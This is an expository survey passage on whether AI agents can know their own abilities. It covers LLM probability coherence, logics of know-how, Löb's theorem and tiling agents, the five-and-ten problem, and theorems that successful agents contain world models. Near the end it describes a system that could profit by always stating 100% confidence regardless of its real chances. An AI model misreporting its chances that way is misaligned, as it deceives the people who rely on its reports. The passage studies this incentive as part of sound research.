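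### Whether language models draw the consequences

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, an early sign that language models do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. After training on sentences of the form "A is B", models often failed to answer questions that started from B and asked for A, though they could reverse the sentence when it appeared in the prompt. At least in the models of that time, learning something in training did not ensure that a model could infer what followed from it.

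Newer tests compare a model's answers to many related questions. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) defines the degree to which one statement entails another as one minus the probability that the first is true and the second false. It estimates this degree from how consistently a model answers across different contexts.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used betting to measure how inconsistent a model's probabilities are. They gave 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that these ranges can form, using a separate session for each question. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 for a return in one range, 0.3833 for the neighbouring range, and 0.8167 for a return in either,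 although the first two add up to only 0.7833. At these odds, a bettor could buy a bet on each range, sell a bet on the two combined, and make a certain profit of about 1.1% of the total stake.

The largest guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the stake for the most coherent model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and 19.9% for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores (the average squared error of their forecasts) ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Two models can therefore forecast about equally well even when one's probabilities contradict each other far more than the other's.

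Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely. Random variation could explain little of its incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Questions that linked two days or two stocks made the incoherence worse, even when the number of questions stayed the same. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, also made it worse. But when they put all 14 questions in a single prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared.

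That last result fits the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge. GPT-OSS-120B could make its answers agree when the related questions were in a single prompt, but usually didn't when each question came alone. An agent with logically closed beliefs would give consistent answers either way. Andrews and Sarkar caution that stated probabilities may not correspond to anything a model believes. They tested the single prompt on only one model, and all their questions were about stock returns. A model's forecast that it will complete a task could similarly be inconsistent with its forecasts for the separate steps, but testing that would require questions about the model's own performance.

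## Plans that depend on the agent's own later choices

Most tasks take several steps, so an agent that begins one relies on choices it has not made yet. By the time it makes them, it may have forgotten something or may reason badly. The theorem that an agent with know-how knows it has that know-how covers only single actions and strategies that fix every later choice in advance. To know that it can finish a longer task, an agent may also need to know how it will choose later.

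### A traveller who forgets her first turning

The simplest case is the traveller's fork with an extra junction before it, which Naumov and Tao call T<sub>3</sub>.

| Her turning at the junction | The road to prosperity at the fork |
|---|---|
| left | left |
| right | right |

The traveller forgets her first turning, so at the fork she cannot tell which row of the table she is in. At the junction, she knows how to reach a state in which she has objective ability, since both turnings lead to one, so H<sub>a</sub>S<sub>a</sub>p is true. But H<sub>a</sub>H<sub>a</sub>p is false, because neither turning leads to a state in which she has know-how.

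Yet the rule "always turn left" would take her from the junction to prosperity. She can work this out at the junction, and she could follow the rule at the fork without knowing which row she is in. But at the fork she will have no reason to prefer the left road. If she remembered adopting the rule and following it, she would know that she had turned left, and she would no longer be forgetful in the way the model assumes. The rule can therefore help her only as a habit, and at the junction she does not know that she will keep the habit.

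Fervari and colleagues' definition of multi-step know-how does not count such a rule as know-how. They trace a strategy from one group of indistinguishable states to the next. After the left turning, the traveller enters the group containing both states of the fork, so the strategy must also work in the state she is not in. Going left there leads to death, so the strategy fails. An agent that has know-how by this definition keeps it at every later step of the plan.

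Under one of their axioms, KhKhφ → Khφ, an agent that knows how to reach a state in which it will know how to achieve φ already knows how to achieve φ. The proof has to join the first strategy to the later ones, but two later strategies may prescribe different actions for the same group of states. Fervari and colleagues therefore put the later strategies in order and, where two overlap, use the one that comes earlier in that order. They point out that the axiom does not suit every kind of knowing how. Someone who knows how to enrol in an excellent swimming course may know how to become a swimmer, but does not know how to swim now.

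A second axiom, Khφ → KhKφ, says that an agent that knows how to achieve φ also knows how to reach a state in which it knows that φ is true. This is doubtful for forgetful agents. The paper's example is a person who knows how to get drunk but, once drunk, will not know that they are drunk.

Memory removes the traveller's difficulty. In *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall*, Naumov and Tao (2017) let an agent's knowledge depend on its whole history of observations and choices. In their example, an agent must give instruction 0 in one state and instruction 1 in another state that looks the same. If it starts in the first state, it lacks know-how, but if it reaches that same state from an earlier one by an instruction that could only have led there, it remembers this and has know-how.

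With perfect recall, the traveller knows at the junction how to reach a state in which she will know how to reach prosperity. An agent with know-how still knows that it has that know-how, because the earlier proof also works with histories in place of states. This solution requires unlimited memory, and the agent still has to use what it remembers.

### Predicting one's own choice

An agent may know of a plan that works and still expect not to follow it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example with a red button and a green one. An agent presses one of them, loses its memory of the press, learns that this is its second turn, and presses again. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

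Pressing green twice is certain to pay $10. But suppose the agent evaluates each press separately, and its current choice gives it no evidence about the other one. If it thinks its other press is green with probability *q*, it expects 10*q* dollars from pressing green and 5(1 − *q*) from pressing red. Green has the higher expected payoff only if *q* is more than one third. An agent that puts *q* below one third will therefore press red both times, which makes its prediction that it would probably not press green correct.

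The decision rule in this example is UDT 1.0, an early version of Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*. An agent following the theory picks the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. UDT 1.0 optimises one choice at a time, whereas Dai's revision, UDT 1.1, optimises the whole policy at once, and an agent using it presses green.

People face something similar with willpower. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* summarises George Ainslie's view that someone who has resisted temptation before can predict that she will resist it again, and so can make commitments. Someone with a history of giving in predicts that she will give in again, and so avoids making them. Both predictions may be accurate, but each also helps to cause the predicted behaviour.

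### An agent that acts only on proof

An agent might try to avoid such traps by proving that its later choices will be good. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to such proofs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They asked when an agent would approve building another agent much like itself, which would approve another in turn, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The same question arises when an agent leaves a decision to its later self.

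Imagine a rover that takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action will get it across a valley. It has maps of every route but no time to compare them today. It could set out now and choose a route tomorrow. From its own program, it can prove that tomorrow it will take a route only after proving in T that the route leads across. Suppose it can also prove that it will find such a proof. To justify setting out, it still needs the premise that if T proves a route leads across, the route does lead across.

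That premise looks harmless, but Löb's theorem (1955) makes it unavailable. The theorem applies to any consistent system that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable":

□(□P → P) → □P

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, constructed so that the system proves L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

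1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too.
2. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable. Together with line 1, this makes P provable. So □L → □P.
3. Now suppose the system proves □P → P. With line 2, it proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is what L says, so the system proves L.
5. It can therefore prove □L, and by line 3 it proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves that this route leads across, then it does" only if T already proves that the route leads across. The rover would then have to compare the routes today and could not leave any reasoning for tomorrow. T also cannot prove such a statement for every sentence, because it would then prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" and, by Löb's theorem, 0 = 1 itself.

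An engineer who trusts T can conclude that the rover will cross safely if it sets out. By the formal definition, the rover has know-how, as Boris did at the chessboard, but it lacks a proof that would allow it to go. It could use a weaker system tomorrow, one that T can prove reliable, but each later self would then need a weaker system than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead adds a predicate for what one may rationally assert. The machine acts once it can prove that success is assertible, which is a weaker requirement than proving that it will succeed.

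Löb's theorem also bears on logics of knowledge. The proof above needs only that the system proves that its theorems are provable, that provability is logically closed, and that whatever is provable is provably provable. Replacing "provable" with "the agent knows" turns the last two into the familiar principles of logical closure and positive introspection. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that S5, the logic of knowledge that Naumov and Tao use, becomes inconsistent once the language includes self-referential sentences like L. An S5 agent knows that whatever it knows is true, so by Löb's argument it would know everything, including falsehoods. The theorem about know-how is unaffected because Naumov and Tao's language contains no such sentences. A modeller who wants an agent to reason in full about its own program must give up part of S5.

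### Taking five dollars when ten are on offer

An agent's proofs about itself can also lead it away from something it is able to do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the source code of its world, in which it gets whichever bill it takes.

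The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. We would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten. But let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof and takes the five.
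2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this by reasoning about its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent has the objective ability to get $10, since taking the ten would pay $10, and everything it proves is true. Its mistake is to treat "if I take the ten, I get 0" as a forecast of what taking the ten would bring, when the sentence is true only because the agent never takes it. The same feature of logic gave the car in Tao and Zhang's game an empty ability to achieve anything by swerving, because the car never swerved. Here it leads the agent to overlook an ability it does have. Thinking longer does not help,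 because a longer search makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several fixes. Their agent favours the five whenever it finds a suitable proof. One fix is to have it accept any proof about the payoffs and take whichever bill looks better. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the correct payoffs are very easy to prove. But if the world pays the same amounts in a more complicated way, the correct proof may be long while the misleading one stays short.

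Using probabilities instead of proofs does not remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it will take the five assigns a probability of zero to taking the ten, so calculating its expected payoff from the ten means dividing zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect a right turn to go badly because it assumes it would be damaged. If this expectation is why it keeps turning left, it never finds out what a right turn would bring when its circuits are undamaged.

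A better remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns from experience what taking the ten pays. This method works by limiting what the agent knows about its own next choice, and it can still mislead the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled policy of stealing. Experience of random thefts would therefore give the agent false beliefs about the consequences of deliberate theft.

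*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the dilemma for an agent that receives a proof of what it will do. If the agent does what such proofs predict, a misleading one can steer it. If it is prepared to defy them, it faces the *troll bridge* problem. In this problem, a troll threatens to blow up a bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and the agent proves that crossing would be a disaster.

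People have no trouble taking the ten. Asked what would happen if they took the five, they may give an odd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind", but they still see that they would be worse off. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of what an agent does when it considers an action it will not take. They do not predict that intelligent machines will take the five dollars.

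### Knowing that one is truthful

Löb's theorem is compatible with some kinds of self-trust. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2015) considers an idealised knower that is truthful (everything it knows is true) and mechanical (some computer program could list everything it knows). Such a knower cannot know both that it is truthful and which program it is. If it knew its program, it could translate "I know that" into a statement about what the program lists and construct a sentence like L, and Löb's theorem would then apply.

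William Reinhardt conjectured that the knower could know that it is truthful and that it has *some* program, as long as it does not know which. Timothy Carlson proved this using difficult mathematics of infinite ordinals. Alexander gives a more elementary proof of a weaker result that covers a wider class of knowers. He shows that a truthful knower whose knowledge is "generic" in a technical sense can be taught that it is truthful and remain truthful. The knowledge that one has some program is generic in this sense.

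Carlson's theorem gives up only the knower's knowledge of which program it is. Alexander's also weakens the account of knowledge:

- The knower's knowledge is still logically closed, but the knower need not know this in every case. The exceptions are inferences whose premise has more layers of "I know that" than the conclusion, such as the step from "I know that *p*" to "*p*".
- Alexander drops positive introspection altogether, so nothing guarantees that the knower knows what it knows.
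- A further axiom covers logically valid statements about particular numbers, which the other changes make necessary.

A rover with this kind of self-knowledge could accept that whatever it knows about the routes is true. But it could not identify a particular program as its own, which it would need to do before copying or rewriting itself. *A machine that knows its own code* (2013) describes the opposite case, a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it is but does not know that it is truthful. The five-and-ten agent knows its own code, so it cannot have the combination that Reinhardt and Carlson allow.

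### Trusting a choice one cannot foresee

The other way around the obstacle is for the agent to rely on expectation instead of proof. Demski and colleagues report that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They build on this to show when an agent trusts its later self, meaning that it does not prefer to modify that self, given the chance.

The result follows almost immediately for UDT 1.1. If only an agent's outward behaviour affects its payoff, any policy that includes rewriting itself is worth the same as a policy that produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. But UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in a single calculation, so it never has to rely on a later decision. Demski and colleagues want an agent to be able to trust its later choices even when it cannot predict them, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the *Vingean principle*.

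The main theorem is about UDT 1.0, which does leave choices for later. Suppose the agent could modify itself now to force a particular later action.

1. Forcing the action is worth the same as not forcing it and taking it anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best available combination of a present action and a later one.
3. The agent expects that if its later action comes from optimising the two together, it will do at least as well as this best combination.
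4. It is certain that optimising the later action on its own would give the same result, and that it will in fact choose by that rule.

The agent therefore expects to do at least as well without the modification. Line 4 excludes cases like the two buttons, where separate choices can miss the best combination. The theorem is also limited to modifications that change a single later choice.

Line 3 contains the assumption that matters most for self-knowledge. The agent must expect at least the value of the best action, though it need not know which action it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call the assumption "rather strong" and close to a violation of the Vingean principle. An overconfident agent can also satisfy it, because it sets no upper limit on what the agent expects. The theorem therefore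 explains why an agent might trust its later self, but doesn't show that the trust is deserved.

Demski and colleagues present their results as mathematical sketches and assume agents that can reason about their own expectations without limit. They would like to use logical induction for more realistic agents, but it allows almost any beliefs early on. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes line 3 by letting the agent misjudge its later choice by some amount, and derives conditions under which the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Even this agent could badly misjudge a particular choice, because the average can shrink to zero while occasional errors stay large.

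## What reliable success forces a learned system to represent

Demski and colleagues' agents reason about what they expect from their own later choices. A neural network that learned its behaviour from data may not do this, and its developers may not know how it chooses its actions. But several theorems show, without assuming anything about how a system reasons, that it must carry certain information if it succeeds often enough.

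### The Knowledge of Preconditions principle

The simplest of these theorems comes from *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016). If a condition is necessary for an action, whenever an agent performs the action, it must know that the condition holds.

Moses gives the example of a bank whose cash machines pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine cannot connect to the rest of the bank, so it does not pay her. It would have the same information if her account were empty, so a machine that paid Alice would also pay a customer with no money. Although the bank's rule is only about accounts, a machine needs information about them to follow it.

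The proof relies on two definitions. A condition is *necessary* for an action if it holds whenever the agent performs the action, in every possible history of the system. An action is *conscious* if the agent's local state (all the information available to it at that instant) determines whether it performs the action. The word does not imply awareness. If a deterministic program acts at every time step, all its actions are conscious in this sense.

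1. Suppose an agent performs a conscious action without knowing that some condition holds.
2. Then there is a possible moment that the agent cannot tell apart from this one and at which the condition is false.
3. The agent's local state is the same at both moments, so it performs the action at the second moment too.
4. It therefore acts while the condition is false, which means that the condition was not necessary.

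The condition can be that the action will succeed. If a conscious action succeeds whenever an agent performs it, in every possible history, the agent knows each time that it will succeed. The same action then works in every state the agent cannot rule out, so the agent has know-how. But success in every possible history is a demanding requirement, and a record of successes is not enough to show that an agent meets it.

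What an agent knows also depends on which histories are possible. In another of Moses's examples, four computers stand in a row, each holding a number, and the first must print the largest. Its own number is 75, and it receives the message "100" from its neighbour. If every computer passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received, this message is enough for the first computer to know that 100 is the largest. But if there might be a fifth computer, the first could not know which number is the largest even after learning all four.

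"Know" has the same thin sense here as in Moses and Shamo's work, and Moses notes that it applies even to the switch of a bedside lamp, which computes nothing. When the switch is off, it "knows" that the lamp is not lit, but if the bulb can burn out, a switch that is on does not know that the lamp is lit. The habitual agent at the lock, which dials the right code because it always dials that code, also counts as knowing that the code will work. The principle shows that an agent's state carries the information, but not that the agent could use it for anything else, such as answering a question. Moses treats these as separate problems for an engineer, who must get the information to the agent and make sure that the agent detects that it has it.

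### When success is only likely

Few learned systems succeed every time. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) extends the principle to actions that only have to succeed with a certain probability. In its example, Alice wants to fire at the same moment as Bob, but every message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages and later fires, whatever she hears back. Bob fires if at least one message reaches him, which happens 99% of the time. Before the time to fire, he sends Alice a "Yes" or a "No" to tell her whether he will, but this reply can get lost too.

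| What Alice receives | How often | Chance that Bob fires, given what she received |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 89.1% | 100% |
| "No" | 0.9% | 0% |
| nothing | 10% | 99% |

After a "No", Alice fires although she is certain that she is firing alone. But when she fires, her average degree of belief that the two are firing together is 0.891 × 1 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.99, which is how often they do fire together. Zamir and Moses prove that this equality holds for every conscious action. By "degree of belief" they mean the probability of success given the agent's local state, whether or not the agent calculates it.

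A very reliable agent must therefore have good evidence of success most of the time. If its success rate is at least 1 − ε², then its degree of belief in success is at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases. Otherwise its belief would fall more than ε short of certainty in more than a fraction ε of cases, and the average shortfall would exceed ε². For example, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time must have a degree of belief of at least 90% in at least 90% of cases.

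However, the agent's degree of belief can be lower than its success rate in most cases. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time could have a degree of belief just under 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and be certain in the other one. The theorem implies even less at middling success rates. An agent that succeeds half the time has an average degree of belief of 50% whether its information separates every success from every failure or does not separate them at all.

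Zamir and Moses point out that agents can improve by not acting when success is unlikely. If Alice held her fire after a "No", Bob would join her in 99.899% of the cases in which she fired, up from 99%.

The equality can fail for agents that choose at random. Suppose the traveller at the fork tosses a coin to choose a road, and only the left road leads to prosperity. She succeeds whenever she goes left, but given her local state before the toss, her chance of success is only 50%. Zamir and Moses exclude such cases by requiring that, given the agent's local state, the condition be independent of whether the agent performs the action. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so they may not meet this requirement.

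### Recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) draw a much broader conclusion from a broader kind of competence. They consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and a *world model* is an estimate of these transition probabilities.

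The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a chain of sub-goals or a choice between several chains. The number of sub-goals in a chain is its *depth*. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent has bounded *regret*, which means that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest chance that any agent could have.

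The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must press the button ten times, and its first move commits it to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most *k* times, or more than *k* times.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | more than *k* |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | more than *k* |
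| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | more than *k* |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | at most *k* |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | at most *k* |

A good agent changes its bet when *k* reaches 3. Someone who sees only these first moves can infer that the door opens about three times in ten. With a hundred presses, the agent changes its bet at 30, which gives a finer estimate. Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state recovers the whole model.

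If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the bound on the error is about 0.06. It is almost the same for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) on goals of depth 1,001. So even an agent that usually fails must carry accurate information about its environment, provided that its goals are deep enough and its success rate is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible. The bound is weaker for rare events, because an error of 0.01 is small for a transition with a probability of 0.5 but large for one with a probability of 0.001.

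Richens and colleagues prove, however, that a short-sighted agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step even though its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

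Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains enough information to reconstruct the model. The proof does not show that the agent plans with such a model, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

### Nayebi's bound on wrong bets

The experiments suggested that good average performance might be enough, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that it is. The proof also covers agents that choose at random. It starts from a single choice between two actions, L and R, which succeed with probabilities *u*<sub>L</sub> and *u*<sub>R</sub>. Normalised regret, δ, is the shortfall from the best possible success rate, divided by that rate.

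1. Suppose L is at least as good as R, and the agent wrongly chooses R with probability *w*.
2. Its success rate is V = (1 − *w*)*u*<sub>L</sub> + *w* *u*<sub>R</sub>, which equals *u*<sub>L</sub> − *w*(*u*<sub>L</sub> − *u*<sub>R</sub>).
3. The best possible rate is *u*<sub>L</sub>, which it would reach by always choosing L.
4. So δ = 1 − V/*u*<sub>L</sub> = *w*(*u*<sub>L</sub> − *u*<sub>R</sub>)/*u*<sub>L</sub>.

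If R is the better action, the same steps apply with the letters swapped. This is Nayebi's Lemma 1.

Suppose L succeeds 80% of the time and R 20%. Then (*u*<sub>L</sub> − *u*<sub>R</sub>)/*u*<sub>L</sub> = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so δ = 0.75*w*. An agent with a regret of at most 0.05 can choose wrongly at most 0.05/0.75 of the time, or about 6.7%. If L succeeded 51% of the time and R 49%, the agent could choose wrongly every time and still have a regret below 0.04. Low regret therefore limits mistakes only when the options' success rates clearly differ.

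In the bets about the door, the two chances always add up to 1. If *m* is the distance of either chance from one half, the lemma becomes δ = *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*). The factor multiplying *w* grows with *m*, so an agent with low average regret places most of its clear-cut bets correctly. It may still get bets close to a coin flip wrong, but when *n* is large these make up a small share of the values of *k*.

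Nayebi uses this to bound the average error of the recovered model. If we count bets as clear-cut when *m* is at least 0.3, an average regret of 0.05 gives an average error of at most about 2/√*n* + 0.067, plus terms that shrink faster. Deeper goals reduce the 2/√*n* term but not the 0.067, which comes from the agent's mistakes. Under Richens and colleagues' stricter assumption about every goal, the whole bound shrinks to zero as goals get deeper.

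### Agents that cannot see everything

Most agents see only part of their environment, so Nayebi uses bets on what the agent will observe. A *test* is a sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that might follow. Before the actions take place, the agent bets on whether the observations that follow will be in the set. Lemma 1 applies again, so an agent with low average regret must be able to predict the outcome of most tests that are not close to a coin flip.

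Such an agent also needs memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but L wins 80% of the time after one and R wins 80% of the time after the other. If the agent's memory is identical in both cases, it must choose L with the same probability *q*. Its regret is 0.75(1 − *q*) after the first history and 0.75*q* after the second, which averages 0.375 whatever *q* is. An agent with lower average regret must remember something that distinguishes the histories. The traveller who forgot her first turning is an extreme case, because one road is certainly right and the other certainly wrong. If she has taken each turning equally often, she will choose the wrong road half the time however she decides.

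In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) keeps the goals about the true states of the environment and shows that an observer can still recover the transition probabilities, even if all states look the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. After placing its bet, the agent can move at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, so it only needs skill to choose the right bet. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals are instead about what the agent observes, and it always observes the same thing, it can be optimal without any information about the transitions.

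The result also covers random policies, but only if their regret is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin for every bet succeeds half the time, so its regret never exceeds one half, even though its choices reveal nothing.

### Narrower competence requires less information

Few agents may be able to pursue every goal in such a large family. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent that is optimal for just one reward function. The paper assumes that an observer initially knows nothing about the environment, so all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely. Learning the agent's policy then gives the observer exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions.

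The reason is that, by symmetry, each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. In every state where two policies choose different actions, swapping the effects of those actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where the other is. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5<sup>20</sup> policies, each assigning one action to each state. Learning which one is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits describe very little of it.

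Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) come closest to the subject of ability in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They define an *affordance* as a situation paired with an action that has roughly its intended result there. For example, trying to pick up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when it is across the room. They prove that an agent that can carry out a set of such intentions must have a partial world model, covering the situations and actions that matter for them.

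An affordance depends on the robot's body as well as its surroundings, so this partial model includes information about what the robot can do. Errors in that information can cause serious failures. Khetarpal and colleagues had a simulated arm stack three blocks and varied how accurately it identified which actions were possible. With a fixed planning budget, wrong affordances led to catastrophic failures even though the arm planned with a perfect simulator.

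### Ranking options without knowing the odds

An agent that chooses well between two actions must carry information about which is better. Lemma 1 also lets us work out whether the agent must know how likely it is to succeed, although Nayebi does not use it for this purpose.

| Chance with L | Chance with R | Regret if the agent always chooses L | Regret if it chooses R 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
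| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.089 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.089 |

The regret is the same in both rows because the lemma depends only on the ratio of the two chances. An agent that always chooses L has no regret in either row, but it succeeds 90% of the time in one and 9% in the other, and its internal state can be identical in both. To choose well between options, an agent has to rank them, but a ranking does not include the agent's absolute chance of success.

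Nayebi proves a related limit for bets on observations. Suppose a device will show either only zeros or only ones, with zeros more likely. Each yes-or-no bet has the same best answer whether the chance of zeros is 0.6 or 0.9, so even perfect betting cannot reveal which probability is correct.

This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' result, because their bets include known numbers. Choosing between "at most 3 openings in 10" and "more than 3" is a ranking, but because the numbers 3 and 10 are known, a series of such rankings is enough to work out the door's absolute probability of opening. An agent that handled all these bets well would carry the information needed to calculate its chance of success at other goals in the same environment. The calculation would require combining the transition probabilities with the agent's own way of choosing and simulating the result. An outside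 observer could do this, and the theorem doesn't require the agent to do it.

### The option to decline

The situation changes if an agent can decline a task and is penalized for failing. Suppose it earns $10 for success, loses $30 for failure and gets nothing for declining. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30 dollars on average, so the agent breaks even at *p* = 0.75.

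| Chance of success | Average value of an attempt | Better decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $6.00 | attempt |
| 0.80 | $2.00 | attempt |
| 0.70 | −$2.00 | decline |
| 0.09 | −$26.40 | decline |

The agent that ranked L above R now has to distinguish the two cases it could previously treat alike. If it attempts both, it loses heavily on the second, and if it declines both, it gives up the profit on the first.

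The argument has the same form as Lemma 1. A wrong decision costs 40 × |*p* − 0.75| dollars on average, so it costs at least $4 when the chance of success is 0.1 or more away from break-even. If an agent earns on average at most $0.40 less per task than the best decisions would, it can make such mistakes on at most 10% of tasks. In general, if success earns G and failure costs C, the break-even chance is C/(G + C). An agent with an average shortfall of R can make wrong decisions at least γ away from break-even on at most a fraction R/((G + C)γ) of tasks.

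Low regret therefore requires the agent's state to carry information about its absolute chance of success, namely which side of the break-even point it is on. But very close to that point, 0.75, a wrong choice adds almost no regret, so the agent can ignore the difference between 0.74 and 0.76. Far above it, the agent should attempt the task whether its chance is 0.85 or 0.99, so it doesn't need to distinguish them.

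The break-even point changes with the stakes. It would be 0.5 if failure cost $10 and 0.9 if failure cost $90. An agent that decided well at many different stakes would therefore have to place its chance of success within a narrow range. Nayebi proves a precise version of this for bets on observations, in which the agent chooses between a test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the lotteries' chances of winning are evenly spaced, the share of lotteries that the agent rejects in favour of the test is an estimate of the test's probability. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.005, the typical error is at most about 0.11.

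For the argument to apply to a real system, the tasks must include some that are worth attempting and some that are not, since an agent that meets only easy tasks loses nothing by attempting them all. The relevant chance of success is the chance given the agent's present skills and what it can observe. If a hard task looks exactly like an easy one, the agent's best decision is the same for both. The agent may also rely on something as simple as the length of the task description, if length predicts failure. It would then carry information about its chances in Moses's thin sense, without any separate estimate of its own ability. Barkan and colleagues gave language models roughly this choice of which tasks to attempt by offering them contracts that paid for success and charged for failure.

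### Statements are not bets

None of these calculations include an agent's statements about its chances of success. If an agent that makes every decision correctly also announced "I am certain to succeed" before each task, including the ones it then declines, its decisions and earnings would stay the same, so its regret would still be zero. Nayebi's agents do produce a "report" when they bet on observations, but that report is itself a bet, because the agent wins or loses by it.

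The same pressure would apply to an agent's statements if its payoff depended on their accuracy. Suppose it states a probability *s* before each attempt and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between *s* and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If its true chance of success is *p*, stating *s* instead of *p* raises its average penalty by (*s* − *p*)². If its average penalty were within 0.01 of the minimum, its typical error would therefore be at most 0.1. But if a company gave tasks to whichever system stated the highest confidence, and paid for each task regardless of the outcome, a system could earn the most by always stating 100%. A system may have learned its decisions under one kind of payoff and its statements under another, so even if it declines the right tasks, it may not describe its chances truthfully.

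## Asking language models in advance whether they will succeed

Researchers can test whether a language model describes its chances accurately by asking it for a probability of success before it starts a task, then comparing that probability with the result. This probability is the model's *in-advance confidence*. Most of these experiments use programming tasks, because automatic tests can show whether the finished program works.

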